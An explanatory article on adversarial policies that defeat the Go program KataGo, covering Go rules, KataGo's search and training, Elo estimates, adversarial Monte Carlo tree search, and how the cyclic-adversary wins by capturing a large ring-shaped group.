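# Adversarial policies that defeat superhuman Go programs

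## How does a Go program come to play better than any human?

An adversarial policy is a game-playing program trained to beat one particular opponent, its victim. It makes only legal moves, but it may play terribly against other opponents. In 2022 and 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained two such programs against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) reports that the better of the two won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, at settings where KataGo was, by their estimate, well above every human player. Amateurs beat the same adversary. A Go expert on the team then studied its games, learned the main trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. Later changes to KataGo stopped particular attacks, but new ones succeeded.

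These defeats make little sense without the rules of Go and some picture of how KataGo picks its moves.

### The rules

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid, with Black going first. Stones don't move once placed, but they can be captured. Stones of the same colour that are adjacent along the grid lines, not diagonally, form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in open space has four. Three stones in an L have seven, because the point in the crook of the L touches two of the stones but counts only once. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent threatens to capture it on the next move. Sometimes the defender can escape atari only by a move that leads straight into another atari,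 and this can repeat in a diagonal path across the board, a pattern called a ladder.

An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds. The opponent can capture a group with only one eye by filling all its outside liberties and then playing into the eye. Go players call a group with two separate eyes alive. The opponent can never fill both eyes, because a stone in either one leaves the group a liberty in the other. A group is dead when its owner can no longer rescue it, and both sides usually leave it on the board, because capturing it takes moves and changes nothing. When two neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack two eyes, the players race to capture each other's group, and in simple cases counting liberties shows who will win. If each group has four liberties, whoever moves first wins. If one has five and the other four, the side with five wins even if the other moves first.

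Without a rule to prevent it, players could capture back and forth forever. White takes a single stone, Black takes the capturing stone back, and the board looks as it did before. The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture, so a player who wants to recapture must first move elsewhere, ideally making a threat that the opponent has to answer. Superko extends the ban to any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board.

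A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Tromp and Taylor (2014), in *The game of Go*, give the version of the scoring rules that matters for the attacks. Under these rules, a form of area scoring, each player gets one point for each of her stones on the board and one for each empty intersection that connects, through other empty intersections, only to her stones. White also receives komi, a fixed bonus for moving second. Komi is usually not a whole number, which rules out ties; Wang and colleagues used 6.5 points.

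Tromp–Taylor scoring counts every stone left on the board, including dead ones. An uncaptured dead stone therefore still counts for its owner, and it can keep the empty points around it from counting as the opponent's territory. People avoid this problem by agreeing which stones are dead and removing them before counting. The first of the two attacks on KataGo depended on this difference. KataGo's training rules remove only enemy stones in pass-alive areas, which a player could hold even if she passed on every remaining turn. Under KataGo's published rules, a self-play game also ends at once when every point on the board belongs to a pass-alive area or a pass-alive group.

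### From position to move

Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, so no program can calculate every line to the end. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, from 2017, instead combined a neural network with a search, and KataGo keeps their overall design.

The network takes in a position and produces two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, which is roughly how likely a careful search is to choose it. The value head estimates the chance of winning from the position. A program can play from the policy head alone, which Go programmers call playing without search. It then plays fast and, judging by the ratings below, about as well as a weak professional.

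Search makes it much better. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position, one position at a time. Each round goes like this:

1. Start at the current position and step down the tree, at each point taking the move with the highest selection score.
2. On reaching a move that is not yet in the tree, add the position it leads to and run the network on it.
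3. Carry the new value estimate back up the path, updating the average for every position along the way.

The selection score goes by the name PUCT. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives it as

PUCT(c) = V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(c))

Here c is a candidate move, V(c) is the average value of the positions explored so far beneath it, P(c) is its probability from the policy head, N(c) is the number of times the search has gone through it, and ΣN is the sum of N(c) over all candidates. A move's score is its average value so far plus a bonus that is larger for moves the policy head favours and shrinks as the search explores them more.

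Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search has gone through a position 100 times. Move A has a policy probability of 60 per cent and has had 80 rounds. Its average value is 0.55 and its bonus is 0.08, so it scores 0.63. Move B has a probability of only 5 per cent and has had three rounds. Its average is 0.50, but its bonus is 0.14, so it scores 0.64 and the search tries it next. Move C is untried, and the policy head gives it a probability of one in a thousand. KataGo starts untried moves at a provisional value up to 0.2 below the average for the position, say 0.35 here, and C's bonus is just 0.01. If nothing else changes, the search needs more than 30,000 rounds before it first tries C. Even quite a deep search can therefore miss a move if the policy head wrongly gives it a very low probability.

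Where the opponent is to move, the search applies the same formula from the other side of the board, using the same network. It expects, in effect, an opponent who plays like KataGo. (The adversary's own search drops that assumption.)

When the budget runs out, the program plays the move that it searched in the most rounds, or picks a move at random with a strong preference for that one. The budget is measured in visits per move, and changing it is the main way to adjust playing strength. Wu used 1,600 visits per move in most of his test matches.

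KataGo's search uses a conventional game simulator to generate legal moves, remove captured stones and score finished games, all exactly. Only the policy and value estimates come from training. The program therefore always determines correctly whether a move captures a group, but it can misjudge how a position will turn out when the capture lies beyond the end of its search tree. It can also fail to explore the line that leads to the capture.

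### Learning from games against itself

KataGo starts from random play and learns without human games. Two copies of the current network play each other, both using search. For each position it stores from these games, the program records how the search divided its visits among the moves and who won the game. Training adjusts the policy head to predict the division of visits and the value head to predict the winner. The loss function is the sum of two cross-entropies (a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from their targets), one for the result and one for the moves, plus a small penalty on large network weights.

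This works because the search usually finds better moves than the raw policy it started from. A network that imitates the search becomes a better player, the better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. KataGo's main run in the 2019 paper lasted 19 days, used at most 28 graphics processors and played 4.2 million games. On a quarter of the turns, KataGo ran a full search of 600 rounds, later 1,000, and kept the result for training. On the rest it searched briefly to get through more games, since each game gives the value head only one win or loss to learn from. At the start of each full search, KataGo mixed random noise into the policy, with a quarter of the weight, so that the search could explore unexpected moves. A new network replaced the current one only if it won at least 100 of 200 games against it.

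Every opponent in that loop is KataGo or a recent ancestor. If neither copy tends to play towards a certain kind of position, that position rarely appears in the training data, and little corrects the network's estimate of it. Over time, the training has come to include some positions from outside ordinary self-play. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that KataGo's official run starts 14 per cent of its self-play games from custom positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches. But somebody has to know about a position, or at least suspect it, before adding it.

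### What KataGo adds

Wu designed KataGo to train efficiently. It took 1.4 GPU-years to train, while Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a reproduction of AlphaZero, took about 74. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo when both used the same amount of search. Several of the changes that made KataGo more efficient are relevant to the attacks.

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, and information from the far side takes many layers to arrive. KataGo therefore includes a few layers of global pooling, which compute averages and maxima over the whole board and feed them back to every point. The network also trains on targets besides the winner: who will own each point at the end, the final score and the opponent's reply. According to Wu, the ownership target helps because a wrong ownership prediction shows where on the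 board the network went wrong, which a loss alone does not. In two-day test runs with equal computation, leaving out the ownership and score targets lowered playing strength by 190 points on the Elo scale explained below, and leaving out global pooling lowered it by 176.

Besides the stones, the last five moves and the rules in force, KataGo's network receives a few inputs computed by hand-written code. These mark stones with exactly one, two or three liberties, stones that a ladder would capture, moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder, moves that ko or superko forbids, and pass-alive areas. In the test runs, removing the Go-specific inputs along with two minor shortcuts for ending games made the program 161 points weaker.

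The ladder and liberty inputs address known failures in Go programs. Beginners learn ladders in their first week. A ladder has almost no branching, but its outcome can depend on a stone on the opposite side of the board, dozens of moves away, and Wang and colleagues describe programs misreading ladders even with thousands of rounds of search per move. Programs also occasionally missed that one side could capture something within a move or two, typically a very large group in a slightly unusual situation, where an intermediate human would have seen it. The hand-coded inputs fixed the ladder problem in KataGo and eased the second problem, but this kind of fix works only for weaknesses someone already knows about. The liberty inputs also cover only groups with up to three liberties, so when a group has four or more, the network has to estimate how many it has.

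### How strong is it?

The network attacked in the 2023 study, called Latest, was the strongest available when the main experiments were run in 2022. By then KataGo had trained for at least 15,881 GPU-days, about thirty times as many as in the original run.

Hardly any top professional has played KataGo in rated games, so its Elo rating has to come from a chain of comparisons. A gap of 400 Elo points means that the stronger player wins about ten games out of eleven. In Appendix E, Wang and colleagues begin with ELF OpenGo, which at 80,000 visits per move won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. They assume that it would beat the best human at least 90 per cent of the time, so they place it 400 points above the top player of the day, who was rated 3845, which gives 4245. ELF's final version was about 150 points stronger, and the original KataGo was about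 as strong as that, so KataGo's 2019 network is rated 4395 at 80,000 visits. Cutting that network to 1,600 visits lowers its rating by about 834 points. Latest without search won only 27 of 3,200 games against the 1,600-visit version, which puts it about 823 points lower still, at 2738. They then derive the higher ratings from games between KataGo networks at different visit counts.

| Player | Elo, estimated for programs |
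|---|---|
| Latest, no search | 2738 |
| Latest, 8 visits | 3063 |
| Best human at the time | 3845 |
| Latest, 512 visits | 4500 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that Latest becomes superhuman at about 128 visits. Tseng and colleagues use a lower threshold, 64 visits, for a stronger network from December 2023. They estimate that network's rating at 3951 with 64 visits, compared with 3877 for the highest human rating on record in May 2024. They calculated this by taking the earlier study's rating of 2738 for Latest without search and adding the newer network's 1213-point lead over it, so their figure isn't an independent check.

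The weakest part of these estimates is probably the anchor. A 20–0 record is statistically compatible with a true win rate as low as 83 per cent, and the opponents were not all number one in the world. As a rough check at the bottom of the scale, KataGo bots playing without search on a public server ranked alongside Europe's top hundred players, though people play less seriously there than in tournaments. The exact threshold, 64 or 128 visits, could easily be wrong. The claim that KataGo is superhuman at 512 visits is more secure, because it would still rank above every human if its estimated rating were 500 points lower.

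More fundamentally, the whole chain assumes that Elo is transitive, as the 2023 paper states explicitly. Elo places all players on a single scale, so if KataGo beats ELF and ELF beats the professionals, KataGo should beat the professionals by the sum of the two margins. This is a reasonable approximation among ordinary strong players.

### What a rating cannot capture

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the assumption can fail. Paper beats rock, rock beats scissors, and scissors beats paper, so no ranking of the three makes sense. This pattern, in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, is non-transitivity. The attacks on KataGo produced a case of it in Go: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. No set of Elo numbers fits all three results. KataGo's rating describes how it fares against players of the kind in the comparison, people and programs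 that try to play good Go. (Whether "superhuman" is the right word for such a player is a separate dispute.)

A rating does not measure exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent gains on average against a fixed player, beyond what perfect play on both sides would give. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts one point, a loss minus one and a draw zero, perfect play averages zero. Someone who picks each option at random a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, because no strategy does better than break even against them. Suppose another player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points a game. No strategy does better, so this player's exploitability is 0.25. The same player breaks even against the evenly random player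 and against someone who always plays rock, so a long record of such matches would not reveal the weakness.

Researchers had good reason to expect a program as strong as KataGo to have few exploitable weaknesses. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play can cycle between strategies when a game is non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. But Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as the players get better. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo partly because they expected it to be hard to exploit. They knew it could not be perfect, since perfect play at Go is beyond any computer, but they did not know how large its weaknesses were or how much work it would take to find one.

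Nobody can compute the exploitability of a Go program exactly, because that would require finding the best possible reply to everything it does. An adversary's win rate gives a lower bound. If an adversary wins 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, the best possible opponent would win at least as many. When an attack fails, the bound stays low, but a better attack may still exist.

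## How do you train an opponent to exploit one particular program?

The method behind the attacks on KataGo comes from simulated robotics. Researchers have known since 2014 that a change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it even when people can't notice the change. They call such an altered input an adversarial example. By 2017 several groups had used similar changes to mislead networks trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial, error and reward. These attacks required the attacker to edit the network's input, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory. A pedestrian, for example, can choose where to stand or walk but can't change individual pixels in a car's camera image. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an attacker could do the same damage just through its actions as another player in the same environment.

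Gleave and colleagues used two-player games between simulated robots, including a penalty shoot-out, sumo wrestling and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Another group had trained the victims by self-play, for at least 680 million time steps each. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training. They rewarded the new opponent only at the end of each game and used no information about the victim except its actions.

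The blocker trained this way never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker wins 86 per cent of its games, while a normal one wins 47 per cent. In sumo, a player that falls over loses immediately, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One of the three humanoid victims fell over in 88 per cent of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents.

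Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims lost simply because they had never met such an opponent in training. They pitted them against one opponent that moved at random and another that lay limp. These won 30 to 50 per cent of some penalty shoot-outs but less than 1 per cent of the games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so in most cases unfamiliarity alone was not enough. Another test blinded the runner by replacing its view of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner lost 78 per cent of games against a normal blocker, up from 47, but won 99 per cent against the adversary, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw of its body.

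Further training protected the runner against that adversary, whose win rate dropped from 87 per cent to around 10. But when Gleave and colleagues ran the attack again on the retrained runner, they got a new adversary that won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner up.

Freezing the victim makes the learning problem much simpler. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state and both players' actions, which Gleave and colleagues write as T(s, a_adv, a_vic). If the victim never changes, its action is just a random draw from a fixed distribution that depends on the state s. The victim then becomes part of the environment, like gravity or friction, and the adversary faces a single-player problem:

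T_adv(s, a_adv) = T(s, a_adv, a_vic), with a_vic drawn from the victim's policy at s

Standard reinforcement learning can work on a problem of this kind. In self-play, by contrast, the opponent changes every time the learner improves.

None of this showed that a strong Go program would have similar weaknesses. The robots were not better than people at anything, and an adversary could often beat them by causing small changes in their movements. A Go program chooses from a limited set of moves and can check its choice by searching ahead.

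### Two other attacks on Go programs

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, used a measure common in poker research, a program's exploitability. Earlier work had calculated it exactly for one form of Texas hold'em with about 10^14 decision points. An exact calculation is impossible in Go, so Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against the frozen program and used its results as a lower bound on the program's exploitability. In games small enough to check, the trained opponent usually got at least 95 per cent of what a perfect opponent would.

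Their opponent uses tree search, and wherever the victim is to move, the search takes the move from the victim's own policy head. They tested this in Go on two programs trained in the style of AlphaZero, which differed in how their value estimates were trained. Each program used 800 rounds of search per move. The program that was stronger in direct matches was easier to exploit. It lost only 23 per cent of its games against the other program, but the trained opponents beat it in roughly 40 per cent of games, compared with roughly 20 per cent for the weaker program.

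Timbers and colleagues then trained in stages, first against a victim with a single round of search, then against one with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 rounds. They report a win rate of around 90 per cent for this run. Wang and colleagues, citing the graph of the run, give 90 per cent against the victim without search and 65 per cent against it with 800 rounds. It is hard to say how impressive these win rates are, because the victim was a private program that had never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 800 rounds its strength was between that of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman.

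Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, used a method closer to the attacks on images. They took positions from recorded games and added one stone, or one of each colour, at points where the extra stones made no difference to the game. They used KataGo with 800 rounds of search as the judge, and counted a stone as making no difference if adding it changed the judge's estimate of the winning chances by no more than 0.1. The attack on move choice succeeded if the target program played a sound move in the original position but, with the extra stones on the board, played one that reduced its winning chances by at least 0.5. In their main example, two added stones lead KataGo to rescue four of its own stones when it could have killed a more valuable white group.

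A single game offered about 600,000 altered positions to try, and the attack succeeded if KataGo failed on any one of them. Without search, KataGo failed at least once in each of 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. When it used 50 rounds of search per move, Lan and colleagues could still get it to choose a bad move in 68 per cent of the games and to misjudge who was winning in 58 per cent. Their abstract gives the 58 per cent figure for losing moves. Three amateur players checked 100 examples sampled from all the experiments and quickly agreed that 90 per cent of the alterations were meaningless. They could identify every bad move KataGo made without search, but only 70 per cent of those it made with search.

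Part of the effect came from the record of recent moves in the networks' input. Lan and colleagues found that the networks rely heavily on the last move. When the researchers averaged KataGo's move probabilities over two orderings of the recent moves, the one-stone attack's success rate against KataGo without search fell from 84 to 58 per cent.

Lan and colleagues differ most from the others in their threat model, the description of what an attacker knows and can do. Their attacker edits the position. Wang and colleagues object that the altered move history is unrealistic, because it implies that KataGo has just chosen to play a pointless stone. Besides, an attacker who could choose the opponent's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot steer a program into their positions during a real game, and they suggest training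 an opponent to do it. In their view, the first version of Wang and colleagues' work had not achieved this either, because its adversary won only if dead stones stayed on the board for scoring. That criticism applies to Wang and colleagues' first program, the pass-adversary, which tricks KataGo into passing too early. Their later program, the cyclic-adversary, wins by capturing a large ring-shaped group.

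### What the attacker can do and know

The KataGo project grew out of a single board position that Michael Dennis, a co-author of both the robotics paper and the Go paper, had devised to make the program blunder. But the attack had to work in complete games from an empty board. The adversary can influence the victim only by placing stones or passing, like any other player. The victim is frozen, so it doesn't learn from its defeats.

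The attacker may run the victim's network on any position and read its move probabilities and value estimate, but she may not see its weights. Wang and colleagues call this grey-box access. Gleave and colleagues allowed their attacker less, since she saw only the victim's actions. Timbers and colleagues assumed similar access to Wang's, since their search also queries the victim's policy.

KataGo's weights are public, but the researchers chose not to use them, which makes the method relevant to any program that an attacker can run but not inspect, such as a commercial one. Freezing the victim is also realistic. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then stop changing it, so that retraining doesn't introduce new faults.

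KataGo's developers publish networks from its entire training history, and Wang and colleagues relied on many of the older ones to train their adversaries. Someone with access only to the final network would have had to find another way to start.

### Training against the victim

Wang and colleagues kept most of KataGo's training system but replaced self-play with victim-play, in which the adversary's network learns from games against the frozen victim. The network learns only from positions where the adversary is to move, because learning from the victim's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo.

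The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in its target, Latest, and uses about one forty-eighth as much computation to evaluate a position. Wang and colleagues also removed features that make KataGo useful for teaching, such as handicap games and varied rules. The adversary has to win under only one set of rules.

The adversary's weights start out random, partly because the threat model rules out copying the victim's. Wang and colleagues also argue that a copy of KataGo with more training might simply become a better Go player, whereas a network trained from scratch has more freedom to find odd strategies that happen to work against this victim.

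A randomly initialized network loses almost every game against a strong one, so the results give it little indication of which moves were better. KataGo's additional training targets, such as the final score, help because they teach the network something about Go even when it loses.

The other remedy is a curriculum, a series of victims that starts with weak ones. For the pass-adversary, Wang and colleagues used six networks from KataGo's training, all playing without search. The earliest came from about a quarter of the way through, and the last was the network called Latest. Whenever the adversary won more than half its games against one network, it moved on to the next.

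The curriculum for the cyclic-adversary had 28 stages, and every victim had an extra rule that kept it from passing too early. The curriculum began with a very early KataGo network, no larger than the adversary's own, and went through eleven networks without search, ending with Latest. After that, the network stayed the same while the amount of search roughly doubled at each stage, from 2 visits per move to 131,072. Once the victim was using search, the adversary had to win more than 75 per cent of its games before moving on.

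The adversary seems to have had to change its approach as its opponents improved, rather than finding one trick early and refining it. An early version that could beat the first network in the series did poorly against later ones, and the finished adversary, which beats Latest, did poorly against that first network. This suggests that KataGo has different weaknesses at different stages of its training.

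### Predicting the victim's mistakes

The adversary also searches before it moves, and its search has to predict what the victim will actually play, including its mistakes. Ordinary tree search is badly suited to this because it assumes the opponent will find the best reply, and in victim-play it would use the adversary's own network to guess that reply. Wang and colleagues therefore developed adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS), in three main versions.

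The basic version, A-MCTS-S (the S stands for "sample"), treats the two players' turns differently. Where the victim is to move, the search runs the victim's network on the position and draws a move at random according to the probabilities from its policy head. Where the adversary is to move at a position x, the search goes to the child position c with the highest score:

score(c) = V_A(c) + α × P(c) × √(S_A(x) − 1) / (1 + S_A(c))

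This is almost the PUCT formula, with P(c) coming from the adversary's policy head and a constant α where KataGo's version has 1.1. The difference lies in S_A and V_A, which replace the ordinary count of positions and the ordinary average value. Both depend on a weight w for each position y in the search tree:

- w(y) = 1 if the adversary is to move at y, or if the game is over
- w(y) = 0 if the victim is to move and the game is not over

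S_A(c) is the sum of these weights over c and all the positions explored beneath it. V_A(c) is the average value of the same positions, using the same weights:

V_A(c) = Σ w(y) V(y) / Σ w(y)

For a move that the search has not yet explored, V_A takes the same provisional value as in ordinary search. The weights exclude the adversary's value estimates for positions where the victim is to move, because the adversary's network never trains on such positions and its estimates there are unlikely to be meaningful. At the end of the search, the adversary picks its move at random, with probabilities proportional to S_A(c)^(1/τ). The lower the constant τ, the more strongly this favours the move that the search explored most.

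An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the change. Suppose the adversary can either set a trap or make a quiet move that gives it a 30 per cent chance of winning. If the adversary sets the trap, the victim has two possible replies. The victim's policy head gives a probability of 0.9 to a blunder that loses the game and 0.1 to a move that refutes the trap and wins.

Ordinary search soon finds that the refutation wins and spends almost all its later rounds on it. The trap's average value therefore falls towards zero, and the search chooses the quiet move. With A-MCTS-S, about 90 of every 100 rounds that go through the trap lead to the blunder. The trap is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the adversary sets it. That is the right decision against this victim, which blunders nine times out of ten, but the same move loses to anyone who sees the refutation.

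The prediction becomes less accurate if the victim also searches. If searching lets the victim find the refutation 80 per cent of the time, the trap is worth only 0.2, less than the quiet move. A-MCTS-S still values the trap at 0.9 because it draws the victim's moves from the policy head alone.

A-MCTS-R, the recursive version, deals with this by running a complete search for the victim at every position where the victim is to move. In the example, it would value the trap at about 0.2 and choose the quiet move. Against a victim with 4,096 visits per move, the adversary's own search takes 4,096 times as much computation. Even then the prediction can be wrong, because the victim's search is partly random and may not choose the same move twice.

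A-MCTS-S++ makes a smaller correction. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and mirror images, eight versions in all, but a neural network may give slightly different answers for each. When KataGo plays without search, and at the starting position of any search, it therefore averages the policy over a random selection of these versions:

P_avg = (1/|G|) × Σ g⁻¹(P(g(x))), summed over the symmetries g in G

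Here G is the set of selected symmetries, |G| is its size, g rotates or reflects the board, and g⁻¹ reverses that change in the resulting probabilities. A-MCTS-S skips this averaging. A-MCTS-S++ includes it, so simulating the victim takes up to eight times as much computation.

Wang and colleagues trained both adversaries with the basic version, A-MCTS-S, at 600 visits per move, and used the other versions mainly to test how much predicting the victim more accurately would help. It helped the pass-adversary a great deal, which won 88 per cent of games against Latest with 8 visits when it used the recursive search, compared with 15 per cent when it used the basic one. For the finished cyclic-adversary, the recursive search made no difference against victims with up to 128 visits, the most they tested in that comparison, and averaging over symmetries didn't help either. Giving the adversary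 itself more than 600 visits didn't improve its results and may have made them slightly worse. Its trap apparently works so often against a searching victim that predicting the victim without search is good enough.

Wang and colleagues propose, for future work, a way to predict a victim that searches using less computation. One could further train a copy of the victim's network to predict the moves that the victim actually makes against the adversary. This would take no more computation per move than A-MCTS-S. But making the copy requires the victim's weights, which the attacker can't access under the threat model, and a predictor that starts from random weights would probably need a very large number of games.

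### What the training cost

Wang and colleagues report their computation in GPU-days on a V100, a graphics processor widely used for training neural networks. They ran it on several newer types of processor and converted the totals.

| Network | V100 GPU-days | Share of Latest's cost | Training games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-adversary | 20.4 | 0.13% | 91,800 |
| Cyclic-adversary | 2,223 | 14.0% | 1.01 million |
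| Latest (the victim) | at least 15,881 | 100% | 56.6 million |

On a single V100, the pass-adversary would take less than three weeks to train and the cyclic-adversary about six years. Nearly all the computation goes into playing the games, and the amount per game rises in proportion to the victim's visits, so the cyclic-adversary needed 14 per cent of Latest's training computation but less than 2 per cent of its games. The late stages of the cyclic-adversary's curriculum, when the victim searched most, took a lot of computation and brought only a small gain at moderate search levels. After using 7.6 per cent of Latest's computation, the adversary was winning 94 per cent of its games against a victim with 4,096 visits. Nearly doubling the computation raised this to 95.7 per cent.

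The figure for Latest is an estimate. KataGo's records list 6,730 GPU-days for an earlier network, and Wang and colleagues multiplied this by about 2.36 because Latest was trained on that much more data. They consider the result a lower bound because the later training used larger networks and more search per move, though they concede that reusing stored network evaluations could have saved enough compute to make the estimate too high. If it is a lower bound, the adversaries' true shares are smaller than the table shows.

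### Why winning is not enough

Wang and colleagues track how much computation the adversary uses in training and during play, as well as its win rate, because a high win rate alone doesn't show that it has exploited a weakness. If KataGo were trained for another year and the new version beat the old one in 97 per cent of games, that wouldn't be an attack. Nor would it be an attack if one copy of KataGo beat another by searching far more deeply. Low computation isn't conclusive either, because someone might discover a much more efficient way to train a strong Go player. That player would beat KataGo after little training simply by playing better Go, and Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to classify that as an attack.

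Researchers look for non-transitivity, in the form of a third player who loses to the victim but beats the adversary. If the adversary won because it was better at Go in general, it should beat the third player even more easily than it beats the victim, so a loss to that player means its success must depend on something particular about the victim. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, the blinded runner played a similar role. It did worse than the normal runner against ordinary opponents, but it beat the adversary almost every time.

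By this standard, a win rate like the 90 per cent in Timbers and colleagues' work is ambiguous. The trained opponent could have reached it by finding a flaw in the program, being the better player, or both.

The differences in strength within the cycle also matter. Three professionals of similar strength could easily form a cycle because of how their styles match up, which would be little evidence of a serious flaw. The gap is far wider with KataGo, since both the pass-adversary and the cyclic-adversary lose to amateurs.

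## How does the cyclic attack beat KataGo?

The pass-adversary wins by getting KataGo to pass while dead stones on the board still count against it. It became harmless once Wang and colleagues gave KataGo the pass-alive defence, a hard-coded patch that keeps the program from passing too early. To beat the patched program, an adversary has to win stones or territory on the board. The cyclic-adversary does this by capturing one group large enough to decide the game. KataGo builds this group itself, in a closed ring around some of the adversary's stones.

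A ring like this can look much safer than it is. Suppose Black owns the ring and White has a few stones inside it that can't escape or make two eyes. Black would normally treat those stones as dead and count the space inside the ring as territory. But they are dead only if Black can capture them before White captures the ring. The two groups are in a race once White also surrounds the ring from the outside and leaves it no room for two eyes elsewhere. If the inner stones have more liberties, White wins the race and captures the whole ring.

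Black can easily prevent this if it responds early enough, for instance by connecting the ring to another living group or capturing part of White's outer wall.

### One game, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the 2023 paper's co-authors, analysed a typical game. KataGo played Black with the pass-alive defence and 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White with 600.

The adversary, playing White, makes weak, unconventional moves from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90 per cent. That estimate is reasonable at this stage, because a strong human player would also have a large advantage as Black.

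At move 20, White starts building a small group in one quarter of the board. Its only eye space is a two-by-two block, which Go players call a square four. By ordinary standards the group is dead, because White can't turn the block into two eyes even by moving first. The adversary builds a group like this in game after game. Elsewhere it plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and lets Black dominate the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps the adversary later. When White plays in the centre, Black is already so strong there that KataGo tends to leave several moves unanswered.

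At move 74, White begins using the apparently dead stones to help surround Black's stones in the top left. This takes more than 100 moves, during which those black stones link up into a loop cut off from Black's other groups. Such loops are very rare in normal games.

KataGo has more than fifty turns to respond. Up to move 189 it has straightforward ways to save the ring and win by a huge margin, and Wang and colleagues think someone who had played for only a few months might find them. It still has one at move 189, but it plays elsewhere, and after that nothing can save the ring. (The paper's text assigns move 189 to White, but Black plays the odd-numbered moves, and the diagram's caption describes it as KataGo's mistake.) The game goes on for another 109 moves, but Black never has a chance to recover. White wins by 83.5 points, according to *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website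 that has the full record.

### What KataGo's win estimate does

In most of the games it loses, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until very late. The estimate often collapses just one move before the adversary captures the ring. By then, the ring has usually been impossible to save for several moves.

In some games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning swings back and forth before the capture. *Game analysis* gives an example in which KataGo played White with 4,096 visits. Its estimate was 91 per cent at move 248 and below 1 per cent on its next turn. It was back above 99 per cent by move 254, fell below 1 per cent at move 266, returned to 99 per cent at move 268 and fell again at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the following move and won by 140.5 points.

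These swings probably happen because the capture keeps moving in and out of range of the search. KataGo's game simulator handles captures exactly, so the estimate can drop sharply once a line of play in the search tree ends with the loss of the ring. A threat that the opponent has to answer delays the capture by two moves, which may push it beyond the end of the tree again. In another game, which Wang and colleagues picked at random, the swings came during a ko fight, when both players make many such threats.

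Wang and colleagues measured the errors with cross-entropy, which KataGo's training minimises. If a program estimates its chance of winning at 99 per cent and then loses, its cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, compared with 0.69 for an estimate of 50 per cent. They compared games in which KataGo had 1,600 visits and the adversary 200 with a baseline of games between two copies of KataGo. In the games that KataGo lost, its cross-entropy was high for most of the game and fell only near the end.

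The adversary's estimates in these games change more slowly and are less extreme. Its network is far smaller than KataGo's, so KataGo's poorer estimates can't be due to the size of its network. The adversary has, though, trained on many games of exactly this kind.

### How often it wins

Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary, at 600 visits per move, against KataGo with and without the pass-alive defence. The defence introduces a weakness in some positions where passing is the right move, and they wanted to be sure the adversary wasn't relying on that weakness.

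| KataGo's visits per move | Pass-alive defence | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | no | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | no | 25 | 72% |

The adversary did slightly better against the unpatched program, so its success doesn't depend on the patch.

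In the January 2023 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues tested an earlier adversary, which had trained for 498 million steps against victims with up to 256 visits. It won 77.6 per cent of 500 games against a superhuman, unpatched KataGo with 2,048 visits, and 72.6 per cent of 548 games against the patched version. They then continued the training against victims with up to 131,072 visits, for a total of 545 million steps. This added less than a tenth to the number of steps but raised the win rate to 97.3 per cent, against an opponent with twice as much search.

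The figures for one and ten million visits are less precise, because they come from only 50 and 25 games respectively. The 72 per cent at ten million visits is compatible with a true win rate anywhere between about 51 and 88 per cent. (An appendix to the paper gives 76.7 per cent instead.) So it isn't clear that going from one million visits to ten million helped KataGo, though both results are well below the 97.3 per cent at 4,096 visits.

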